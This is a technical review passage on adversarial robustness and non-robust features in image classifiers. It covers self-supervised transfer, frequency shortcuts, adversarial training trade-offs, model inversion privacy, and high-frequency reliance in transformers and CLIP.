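A supervised network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. Their doubt came from backdoor attacks, in which someone adds a meaningless pattern to the training images of one class so that the network later gives that label to any image with the pattern. The pattern predicts the label but has nothing to do with the objects. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under many training objectives, and compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods:

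- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two randomly altered copies of one image, and different outputs for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of each image and trains a network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the researchers have added to the images.

Each method produces an encoder. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each encoder's outputs and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. For each training objective, they calculated relative usefulness by dividing the accuracy after training on images that contain only one kind of feature by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. A score of 1 means that the features alone are as useful as complete images.

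The researchers built the image sets much as Ilyas and colleagues had built their robust and control datasets, by changing random pictures to match a supervised network's activations. They used an adversarially trained network for the robust set and a standard network for the non-robust set. These are the relative scores on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Training objective | Robust features | Non-robust features |
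|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four training objectives was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which help only under the objective they came from.

That conclusion is harsher than the CIFAR-10 scores justify. The diffusion encoder scored 0.51 on non-robust features, half its usual accuracy, while guessing would score only a little above 0.1.

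### Whether the way the perturbations were made explains the result

The comparison between the robust and non-robust sets is uneven. The researchers let the robust images change without limit, so the visible content could come to match the label. They limited the non-robust changes to an $L_2$ norm of 0.5, so those images still look like the random ones they started from. A supervised network has to learn whatever predicts the label, however faint, but a model trained to fill in missing patches can do so almost perfectly without using changes that small.

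There is also the question of where the perturbations came from. The researchers made them with a supervised network, so they may contain only what supervised networks respond to. An appendix by Li and colleagues tests this with perturbations made by self-supervised models, starting from random noise instead of photographs. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where chance is 10%:

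| Model that made the perturbations | Supervised training | Contrastive training | Masked-image training | Diffusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 19% | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Masked-image | 12% | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 14% | 14% | 18% | 31% |

The contrastive row is partial evidence against both objections. Contrastive training reached 60%, so an encoder can learn from faint perturbations without labels. Supervised training on the same images reached only 19%, so transfer is also poor in the other direction. With photographs as the starting images, the gap narrowed to 42% against 22%.

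The masked-image row is weak evidence because its perturbations may contain little that any method could learn. They were as useful to a contrastive encoder as to a masked-image one, and neither encoder did well.

The 60% accuracy is also evidence against the paper's title. It was measured on unperturbed photographs, so the perturbations must have contained something that predicts the class of new photographs. Supervised training on the same images evidently fitted the labels in some other way. This suggests that a feature's usefulness depends on the learner as well as the data, which doesn't mean the feature isn't real. The comparison with backdoors also fails, because learning a planted pattern does not help a network classify clean images.

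"Shortcut" is also an odd word for this result. A shortcut fails under conditions that the task was meant to cover, and those conditions don't include a new training objective, because a classifier's objective doesn't change while it is in use. Poor transfer to masked image modelling is therefore no evidence that a supervised classifier will fail on photographs taken later.

### Attacks that cross from one objective to another

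Li and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between encoders that all learned from ordinary images, so their test avoids the strange training sets. They attached a linear classifier to each encoder, made the examples for one and tried them on the others. The examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between encoders trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, then which of these features a network learns depends more on its training objective than on its architecture.

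Part of the barrier comes from how contrastive attacks work. The contrastive loss normally includes random alterations of the image and extra layers after the encoder. Attacking this full loss lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Without the alterations and extra layers, the attack lowered it to 59.8%. A simpler attack, which pushed the encoder's output away from its original value, lowered it to 33.2%. A direct attack on the classification loss lowered it much further, to 0.8%, but the researchers accept that the distinction between objectives "is not absolute".

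Self-supervised encoders have fragile features of their own. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven such encoders and one supervised network on ImageNet. The self-supervised models lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy on average across many kinds of attack, and the supervised one lost 55%. This is compatible with each objective having its own non-robust features, but it rules out the idea that training without labels removes them.

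Contrastive models differed more from one another than most of these models did from the supervised one. Three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method, lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy. Extra layers added after the encoder account for most of the improvement from the first version to the second, according to Çağatan and colleagues. The categories "contrastive" and "supervised" may therefore be too broad to predict which features a network will use.

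*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2021) also reports that robust features transfer better. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes a change to contrastive training that strengthened robust features and had no significant effect on non-robust ones, and suggests that the stronger robust features explain the encoders' better generalization. Neither paper shows that non-robust features don't transfer at all. *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, by contrast, attributes the fragility of networks retrained on a new dataset to non-robust features that they learned on ImageNet and kept using. However, a network may keep using a feature that no longer helps it much.

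### Robust features under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues also re-examined the claim that standard training on robust images gives a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had measured robustness with projected gradient descent, which can miss damaging perturbations. Li and colleagues added AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that is less likely to miss them.

On CIFAR-10, with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, a network trained on one robust dataset kept 15.2% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 3.4% under AutoAttack. For another robust dataset, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, the corresponding accuracies were 17.9% and 0.4%. Encoders trained on robust images with the self-supervised objectives did not become meaningfully robust either. The researchers concluded that the original result gave a false sense of robustness.

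The results in their own appendix make that hard to accept in full. Supervised networks trained on the $L_2$ robust dataset without random alterations of the images kept 8% accuracy under an $L_2$ AutoAttack, and those trained with flips, crops and colour changes kept 21%. The higher figure is close to the 22% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for a limit of 0.5, and hard to reconcile with 3.4%. It is safer to conclude that robust images give a supervised network modest robustness that depends heavily on the details of training.

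The result for self-supervised encoders is consistent with Crawford and colleagues' finding that standard training picks up non-robust features even from a robust dataset. Li and colleagues infer that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability, but Ilyas and colleagues had already said they were not claiming it was.

### A search for frequency shortcuts across ImageNet

Changing the test images is more relevant to how a classifier will behave in use. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Shunxin Wang and colleagues extended their search for frequency shortcuts from ten ImageNet classes to all 1,000. Their 2023 method ranked frequencies by removing them one at a time, which would have been too slow for 1,000 classes and could miss frequencies that matter only in combination.

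The new method searches from coarse to fine. It divides the spectrum of a 224-pixel image into square patches 56 coefficients wide, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures the network's loss for every class on training images filtered to those patches. After 500 trials, the selections with the lowest loss for each class go on to the next stage, which divides the surviving frequencies into patches half as wide and again keeps 60%. After six stages, the patches are two coefficients wide and the selection for each class contains $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum.

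A full search took 220 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimated that the older method would need 8,500 hours, nearly a year, assuming its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

The search also found cues that the older method missed. On the ten-class dataset, a ResNet-18 recognised 90% of ox pictures from the frequencies the new search selected, but only 2% from those chosen by the old ranking. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 selected different frequencies for the same class, but the filtered pictures had similar stripes that differed mainly in direction. A frequency shortcut is therefore better described as a kind of texture than as a fixed list of frequencies.

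To count shortcuts, the researchers set a threshold $t$. A class is a shortcut class if the network correctly classifies more than a share $t$ of that class's test images after its mask has removed everything else. They tested two convolutional networks, a vision transformer (ViT-b) and CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers. The numbers of shortcut classes, out of 1,000, were:

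| Model | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.3$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.7$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-b | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

All four models can recognise many classes weakly from a twentieth of the spectrum, but very few reliably. The counts depend on both the mask size and the threshold. With 22% of the frequencies, ResNet-18 has 642 shortcut classes at $t=0.5$ instead of 22, but images filtered this lightly look almost the same as the originals.

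This definition leaves out false positives, which the 2023 study had counted. This matters because the search picks whichever mask makes the network most confident of a class, even if the filter itself creates the cue. The only class above 0.9 for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network recognised 66% of whole pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. The researchers infer that it relies on the dominant frequencies at the expense of other information. But a filter that keeps a small, scattered set of frequencies may also leave a mesh-like pattern, similar to a window screen, in any picture.

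On the test set with tabby cats in place of Siamese cats, the ten-class ResNet-18 gave the expected label, "Siamese cat", to 27% of unfiltered pictures and 89% of filtered ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the shortcut is present in the new pictures. Here too, one can't tell whether the cue was in the pictures or came from the filter without knowing how often the network also labels filtered pictures of frogs and trucks "Siamese cat".

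### Where shortcut classes did better and worse

The researchers then compared accuracy on shortcut classes with accuracy on the remaining classes, using the original test images and four other test sets. On the original images, all four models did better on the shortcut classes. The other test sets gave these results:

| Test set | Contents | Shortcut classes compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
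| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure | Generally better |
| ImageNet-C | Original test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions | Generally better |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes | Worse |

Shunxin Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to texture, because most of the shortcuts they found correspond to textures. New photographs contain the same textures as the old ones, and most corruptions leave them largely intact, but a cartoonist may omit an animal's skin texture or replace it with flat colour. To check this explanation, the researchers also applied each class's mask to the shifted images. The models recognised far less from filtered drawings and renditions than from filtered photographs. In one example, a model correctly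 labelled a dugong (a sea mammal) in corrupted photographs but not in other renditions. Sketches also lack colour, which would remove any shortcut that depends on it.

The better results on ImageNet-v2 and ImageNet-C are not strong evidence that shortcuts help, because shortcut classes were easier to begin with and easy classes tend to stay easy when the images change a little. The reversal on ImageNet-R is more informative, because the same group of classes went from doing better than the others to doing worse. But the groups also differ in many other ways. For example, classes whose members share a distinctive texture may be harder to recognise in drawings, for people as well as networks. Retraining a network without the cue, as Şirin and colleagues did for ground surfaces, would show whether the reversal comes from the shortcut or from these other differences, but this would take a lot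 of compute on ImageNet.

The shortcut classes were also more robust to a single-step adversarial attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. The researchers attribute this to such small changes hardly altering a texture. The comparison again favours classes that were easier from the start, and a single-step attack is weak. Still, the result gives no sign that these shortcuts are the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A network could stop using either kind of feature and still use the other.

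### What a score on shifted data can hide

Researchers often use accuracy under distribution shift to judge whether a model has learned more than superficial cues. This test works only if the shift removes those cues. ImageNet-C mostly does not remove texture, so a model that relies on texture can score well on it and appear to have learned object shapes.

Accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C can mislead about how much a model depends on shortcuts. CCT and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 80.6% and 80.1%, and CCT is more accurate on ImageNet-C, at 57.7% against 48.9%. Yet the search found about four times as many shortcut classes in CCT as in ResNet-50 at $t=0.5$.

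The researchers think CCT does well because it uses other cues as well as the frequency ones. On its strongest shortcut classes, CCT was more accurate with whole pictures than with filtered ones, which was not true of the other three models. But the two networks also differ in architecture and training, so the shortcuts may have little to do with the nine-point gap. Either way, no one could have told from the corruption score alone how well CCT performs with 5% of the spectrum.

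Shunxin Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks take shortcuts into account explicitly. One way to do this is to filter the shifted images with their masks and test whether the model can still classify them from the suspected cue. If it can, a good score on that test set is weak evidence that the model has learned anything else. To be convincing, the check would also need false positive rates, because the filter's effects could be mistaken for a cue in the images.

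## What a model loses and gains when it is made to ignore the features

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network ignore fragile and invisible patterns, lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the patterns are partly useful. The loss is smaller than it used to be. Adversarial training also changes which kinds of image damage a network can tolerate, and possibly how much the network reveals about its training images.

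### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, which hides the cost. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary images with the published accuracy of a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The last two columns describe the most robust model for each dataset and perturbation limit:

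| Dataset and limit | Mean gap to standard model | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | −3.5 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | −7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | −8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | −17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |

Robust models now lose less accuracy on ordinary images than older figures suggest. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on ordinary images and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best standard model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%. Some of the robust models' improvement comes from larger networks. Among the robust models that Reznik and colleagues used, a ResNet-101 scored 71.0% on ordinary images and 42.2% under attack, while a transformer with more than four times as many parameters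 scored 79.7% and 62.3%. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

The gaps in the table are approximate. For about half the comparisons, nobody had published a figure for the same architecture, so the reference model uses a similar one. The most robust $L_2$ model on CIFAR-10 beats its reference by 0.2 points, but the reference is a smaller network. In each ImageNet comparison, both models have the same architecture, so the 8.5-point gap is more reliable.

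Part of the 8.5-point loss probably came from the difficulty of adversarial training rather than from losing the non-robust features. Adversarial training sets a network a harder task, which may need more capacity or data, and the loss shrank as networks and training methods improved, although the photographs stayed the same. Theory gives some reason to think that the loss won't always fall to zero. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves for another simple kind of data that adversarial pretraining can lower ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. Neither result shows how much of the loss is unavoidable for photographs.

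### Fourier heat maps and image corruptions

Yin and colleagues measured what this training changes by disturbing images with one wave at a time. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a pattern that contains only the wave at position $(i,j)$ of the spectrum, scaled to an $L_2$ norm of 1. They changed each test image $X$ to

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the strength of the wave and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and did this separately for each colour. The network's error rate on the changed images gives one number for each wave. Plotting these numbers at their positions in the centred spectrum gives a Fourier heat map.

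On CIFAR-10 the researchers used $v=4$, eight times the $L_2$ limit in the table above. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. Adversarial training and adding Gaussian noise (an independent random change to every pixel) to the training images each made the network far less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added random noise containing only the few lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

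These maps suggest which kinds of damage each network should withstand. Noise has much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, and blur removes fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies. The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted test images. Each accuracy on corrupted images below is an average over five levels of severity. The low-pass network received only the lowest 22% of the coefficients, in training and in testing:

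| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

All three alternatives did better than the standard network on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. The 2019 comment on Ilyas and colleagues' paper reported a fall from 85.7% to 55.3% for fog, but Yin and colleagues' paper gives those figures for the most severe contrast corruption. In the table, adversarial training lowers accuracy by only 5 points on low-contrast images, compared with 9 points on ordinary ones, so the 17-point loss on fog is better evidence of a trade-off.

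The low-pass network lost 4 points on ordinary images, less than half as much as the adversarially trained one. Losing fine detail is therefore probably not the only reason adversarial training lowers performance on these images.

One experiment went against the frequency account. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption, and added it to the training images. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest.

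They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. The reason may also be that fog noise matches the strength of fog at each frequency but not how the waves line up, so the two look quite different. Either way, knowing which frequencies a corruption affects is not enough to predict whether training on those frequencies will help.

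A network can be made more robust to corruptions without losing accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers also trained a network with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that does not target any one band of frequencies. They first removed the brightness and contrast changes that would have resembled the test corruptions. The network scored 96.9% on ordinary images, 94.6% on fog and 86.1% on average across the corruptions.

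### Penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies

Adversarial training changes much more than a network's use of frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, tried to change that alone. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and took its Fourier transform, which shows how strongly the loss responds to a slight change in each wave. Let $P_k$ be the share of the gradient's power at distance $k$ from the centre of the spectrum. For images $N$ pixels wide, they made a network insensitive to all but low frequencies by minimising

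$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Other versions favoured middle frequencies, high frequencies, or an even spread over all of them. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on 25 ImageNet classes, and tested the ImageNet networks on mildly corrupted images too:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | Subset, fog | Subset, reduced contrast |
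|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Low frequencies | 87.1% | 84.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Middle frequencies | 90.6% | 86.2% | 53.1% | 46.7% |
| High frequencies | 93.5% | 87.3% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Even spread | 87.9% | 88.5% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

Favouring low frequencies lowered accuracy by almost 8 points on CIFAR-10 but barely lowered it on the larger photographs. Image size could explain much of the difference. The favoured band reaches only about five cycles per image on CIFAR-10, but about 37 on 224-pixel images, which is more than twice the frequency of the finest horizontal wave a CIFAR-10 image can hold.

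A penalty that spread the network's reliance evenly across frequencies raised accuracy on the larger photographs by 4 points, so the standard network was not making the best use of the spectrum on those images. But penalties that favoured only middle or only high frequencies also raised accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from the penalty reducing overfitting to a small training set, whichever band it favours.

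The fog results also complicate Yin and colleagues' explanation. Both the low-frequency penalty and adversarial training made networks most sensitive to low frequencies. But the penalty left accuracy on fog almost unchanged, while adversarial training cut it from 44.6% to 13.7%, so sensitivity to low frequencies can't by itself explain that drop.

### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

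A robust network classifies some ordinary photographs correctly that a standard one gets wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that in these photographs fine detail actively misleads the standard network. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an $L_2$ limit of 1, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
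|---|---|---|
| **Standard network right** | 66.14% | 10.00% |
| **Standard network wrong** | 4.28% | 19.57% |

They call the 2,140 images (4.28%) "jammed". A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 50 cycles let the standard network classify 31.8% of them correctly. A stricter cutoff of 30 cycles reduced that network's accuracy to 23.7% on the 10.00% of images that only it had classified correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the misleading detail would have the same effect in other images. They combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combination the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They conclude that the detail misleads only when it lines up with the coarse structure of its own image.

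Small changes to the images fixed some errors and introduced others. After the researchers cropped 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 images in the jammed group left it and 873 others joined. They describe the errors as a persistent property of the model and the data, which small changes redistribute but do not remove.

One would also expect all of this if the two networks simply made somewhat different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare standard networks with 17 robust ones but never with other standard networks. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) had made that kind of comparison earlier, in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They trained a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times with the same method, reaching about 76% accuracy each time. When one network classified an image correctly, another got it wrong 5.87% of the time, which comes to about 4.5%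 of all images (0.76 × 5.87%).

So a second standard network would have correctly classified about as many of the images the first one got wrong as the robust network did. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared models of similar accuracy and found that the more their training methods differed, the more images only one of a pair classified correctly. The 4.28% is therefore not evidence that fine detail misleads the standard network.

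The recovery after filtering has a similar problem, because the standard network's accuracy on the jammed images is zero by definition and no change to them can lower it. The same filter caused errors on 15% of the images that both networks had classified correctly, where accuracy could only fall. The jammed images it corrected make up 1.4% of the whole validation set, while the errors it caused in the other group make up 9.9%.

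Many of the jammed images may just be borderline cases. The standard network's average confidence on them was 52%, compared with 66% on the images that only it got right. A small crop would change the answer on many borderline images, from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, much as Zhang and colleagues observed.

The 0.17% result rules out the idea that jammed images contain a pattern which produces the same wrong answer wherever it appears. But the combined pictures kept all the coarse content of an image the network already recognised, so fine detail from a correctly classified photograph might have had just as little effect.

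Fine detail may still mislead networks on some photographs. Wang and colleagues' object detector did better on some pictures after low-pass filtering, although the same objection about selection applies to that result. A fairer test would repeat the filtering on images that a second standard network gets right and the first gets wrong. If filtering corrected clearly fewer of those than of the jammed images, that would support Zhang and colleagues.

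### Non-robust features and the privacy of training images

Ignoring non-robust features may make a model more vulnerable to model inversion attacks, a weakness that accuracy doesn't measure. In such an attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network uses it to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that networks resist this attack when they rely on non-robust features, which help to identify a person but don't show what the person looks like.

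They first examined three existing defences meant to limit how much a network depends on its training images. Across 18 networks, with and without these defences, those that leaked less were generally easier to fool with tiny perturbations. A statistical model based mainly on accuracy under attack accounted for about 93% of the variation in leakage.

To test for a causal link, they reversed adversarial training. Their method perturbs a picture of one person until the network identifies it as another, $y'$, and then trains the network to give that second answer:

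$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\Big].$$

The second term resembles training on Ilyas and colleagues' adversarial examples with random target labels, but the first term keeps ordinary pictures and labels in the training. The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks, five with the second term and five without it. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate network recognised the right person in it. The success rate was 84% without the second term and 6.5% with it.

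The treated networks are easier to fool than standard ones, but the difference appeared only when attacks were limited to much smaller changes to the image than the usual 8/255. Every network that the researchers tested at 8/255, including the standard ones, had zero accuracy under attack. At a limit of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step, an undefended ResNet-152 kept 90% accuracy, while one with an existing privacy defence fell to zero.

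Adversarial training might then make training images easier to reconstruct, and Torp and colleagues suggest that robust models may be inherently worse for privacy. Their main experiments cover only face recognition. The low success rate could also be partly due to the attack, which follows the network's gradients to find a face. If a treated network's gradients no longer lead to a face, this attack will fail even if the network still holds information about the person that another attack could extract.

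## How architecture, pretraining scale and training data change high-frequency reliance

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Newer systems often use transformers, learn from far more images, or train on captions instead of class labels. Architecture and training affect how much a model relies on fine detail, but this reliance doesn't simply shrink as models grow, which suggests it isn't just a quirk of the older designs. Many of the comparisons change several things at once, which makes the cause of any difference hard to identify.

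### Convolution and self-attention

Both kinds of network turn an image into a feature map, a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. A convolutional layer computes each new value as a weighted sum over neighbouring positions, and the weights can be negative. With weights of −1, 2 and −1 along a row, a uniform region gives 0, while values that alternate between 1 and −1 give 4 and −4. Such a layer removes the lowest frequency and amplifies the highest. Other weights would blur the map, so whether a convolutional layer amplifies fine variation depends on its weights.

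A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In self-attention, each new token is a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$z_j=\sum_i a_{ji}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ji}>0,\qquad \sum_i a_{ji}=1.$$

Here $v_i$ depends only on token $i$, and the weight $a_{ji}$ depends on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. All the weights are positive, so this step cannot subtract one token from its neighbour. Equal weights over three positions leave a uniform region unchanged but shrink the alternating values to a third of their size.

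Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, compared how trained vision transformers and ResNets process high frequencies by taking the Fourier transform of the feature map after each layer. In a vision transformer on ImageNet, self-attention almost always reduced high frequencies, except in the early layers, where it increased them. The layers between the self-attention layers, which process each token separately, amplified them. A ResNet tended to amplify high frequencies overall. When they added noise to the test images, the ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the transformer to low-frequency noise.

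Self-attention can be a low-pass filter on the feature map without making the transformer insensitive to fine detail in the image, because the feature map's frequencies differ from the image's. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image is only 14 patches wide, so the highest frequency in its feature map is 7 cycles across the image. The network has to store any finer detail in the values inside each token. If a woven texture covers the whole image, every token can hold the same value for it, and averaging across tokens leaves that value unchanged.

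### Transformers and ResNets on filtered images

*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared a vision transformer, ViT-B, with two ResNets trained with the same data augmentations. On ordinary ImageNet images, ViT-B scored 82.0%, ResNet-50 79.8% and ResNet-101 81.6%. ViT-B also did better than the ResNets on low-pass test images, but worse on high-pass ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise reports that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture in ImageNet images than vision transformers do.

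This comparison doesn't hold size fixed, since ViT-B has 86.6 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. But extra size should help on both low-pass and high-pass images, so it probably doesn't explain ViT-B's weakness on high-pass images. The filters are a bigger concern. Bai and colleagues filtered only the test images, so the architectures may differ partly in how well they handle unfamiliar images. Their low-pass formula, as printed, also keeps every wave that is coarse in at least one direction, which would let fine vertical and horizontal stripes through.

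Transformers can use fine detail better without giving up self-attention. Training ViT-B to imitate a convolutional network raised its accuracy to 83.6%, mainly through better use of high frequencies. Three transformers of similar size that use convolution-like operations or feature maps at several scales matched ViT-B on low-pass images and beat it on high-pass ones.

In a better-controlled test, Bai and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same but trained with adversarial perturbations of up to 2/255. High-frequency perturbations raised accuracy on ordinary images from 82.0% to 83.0% and improved performance on high-pass images. With low-frequency perturbations, accuracy on ordinary images was 81.9%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, but here the network also trained on ordinary images throughout and finished with a period of normal training. The standard transformer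 apparently hadn't used all the useful fine detail in the images.

### Whether self-attention has to lose detail

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that a transformer inevitably dilutes high frequencies as it gets deeper, and that the other parts of the network, such as the connections that carry each layer's input forward, can only slow the loss.

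Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that this depends on the learned weights. They analysed a simplified layer that adds the result of self-attention to its input. Suppose that averaging multiplies some pattern across the tokens by $a$, and that the layer's other weights multiply it by $h$. The whole layer then multiplies the pattern by

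$$1+ah.$$

For a uniform pattern, $a=1$. For a varying pattern, $a$ is smaller, for example 0.2. If $h=0.5$, the layer multiplies the uniform pattern by 1.5 and the varying one by 1.1, so the map becomes smoother. If $h=-0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the variation becomes stronger relative to the average. A negative $h$ lets the layer subtract the average even though the attention weights are all positive.

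Four trained ImageNet transformers became smoother with depth, while a small trained CIFAR transformer became less smooth. The models differ in size as well as data, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. This analysis also uses "high frequency" in an unusual sense, to mean any difference between tokens, so a picture that is light at the top and dark at the bottom would count as containing high frequencies.

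### What pretrained encoders retain

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) measured how much information about an image's frequencies survives in three pretrained encoders, two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2. They fitted linear models that use an encoder's activations to predict the share of the image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands. The average correlation between predicted and true shares was 0.26 to 0.42 just after the patches entered the network, 0.71 to 0.76 halfway through, and 0.52 to 0.63 after the last layer. The drop in the second half was about equal across the bands, which is evidence against a steady, selective loss of high frequencies.

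*ResVision* (2026) measures how well a vision-language encoder preserves what fine detail looks like, rather than how much of it there is. Each of the encoder's tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the paper reports the frequency at which a linear reconstruction from a single token still explains half of the variation. That frequency fell from 16 cycles per token just after the patches entered the network, which is the most the region can hold, to 0.77 after the full encoder. Merging neighbouring patches into one token would by itself have left 8.63 cycles, so most of the loss came from elsewhere in the encoder. A linear readout of one final token therefore recovers little more than broad shading, though a nonlinear one might recover more.

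The two results are compatible if encoders discard the exact pattern of fine detail but keep a summary of it, which could be enough to recognise a texture. Neither measurement shows whether a classifier uses the information.

### Model size, training objective and data

In the largest models tested with blurred images, fine detail affects some decisions much more than it affects overall accuracy. Wolff and colleagues blurred the input images of a large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a web-scale collection of captioned images. Their best blur roughly halves the amplitude of waves with 17 cycles per image and weakens finer ones further. With this blur, accuracy on a benchmark of mostly distorted pictures fell from 78% to 72%, while the share of decisions that followed shape instead of texture rose from 60% to 96%.

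A transformer with 22 billion parameters followed shape 87% of the time without blur. It differs from the CLIP model in size, training data and objective, so the higher figure can't be attributed to size alone.

The effect of input resolution can also be mistaken for an effect of the training objective. Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, followed shape 99% of the time, and earlier work suggested that its generative training might be the reason. But Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the CLIP model's input in the same way and enlarged it again, CLIP went from following shape 60% of the time to 91%. Resolution can therefore explain most of the difference between the two models.

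Comparisons between CLIP and DINO have a similar problem because the encoders differ in objective, training data and how they combine their tokens into one output. Bensaid and colleagues found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 classified high-pass images more accurately than CLIP. Kitessa and Zhao found that DINOv2 loses frequency information in its final step, while CLIP does not.

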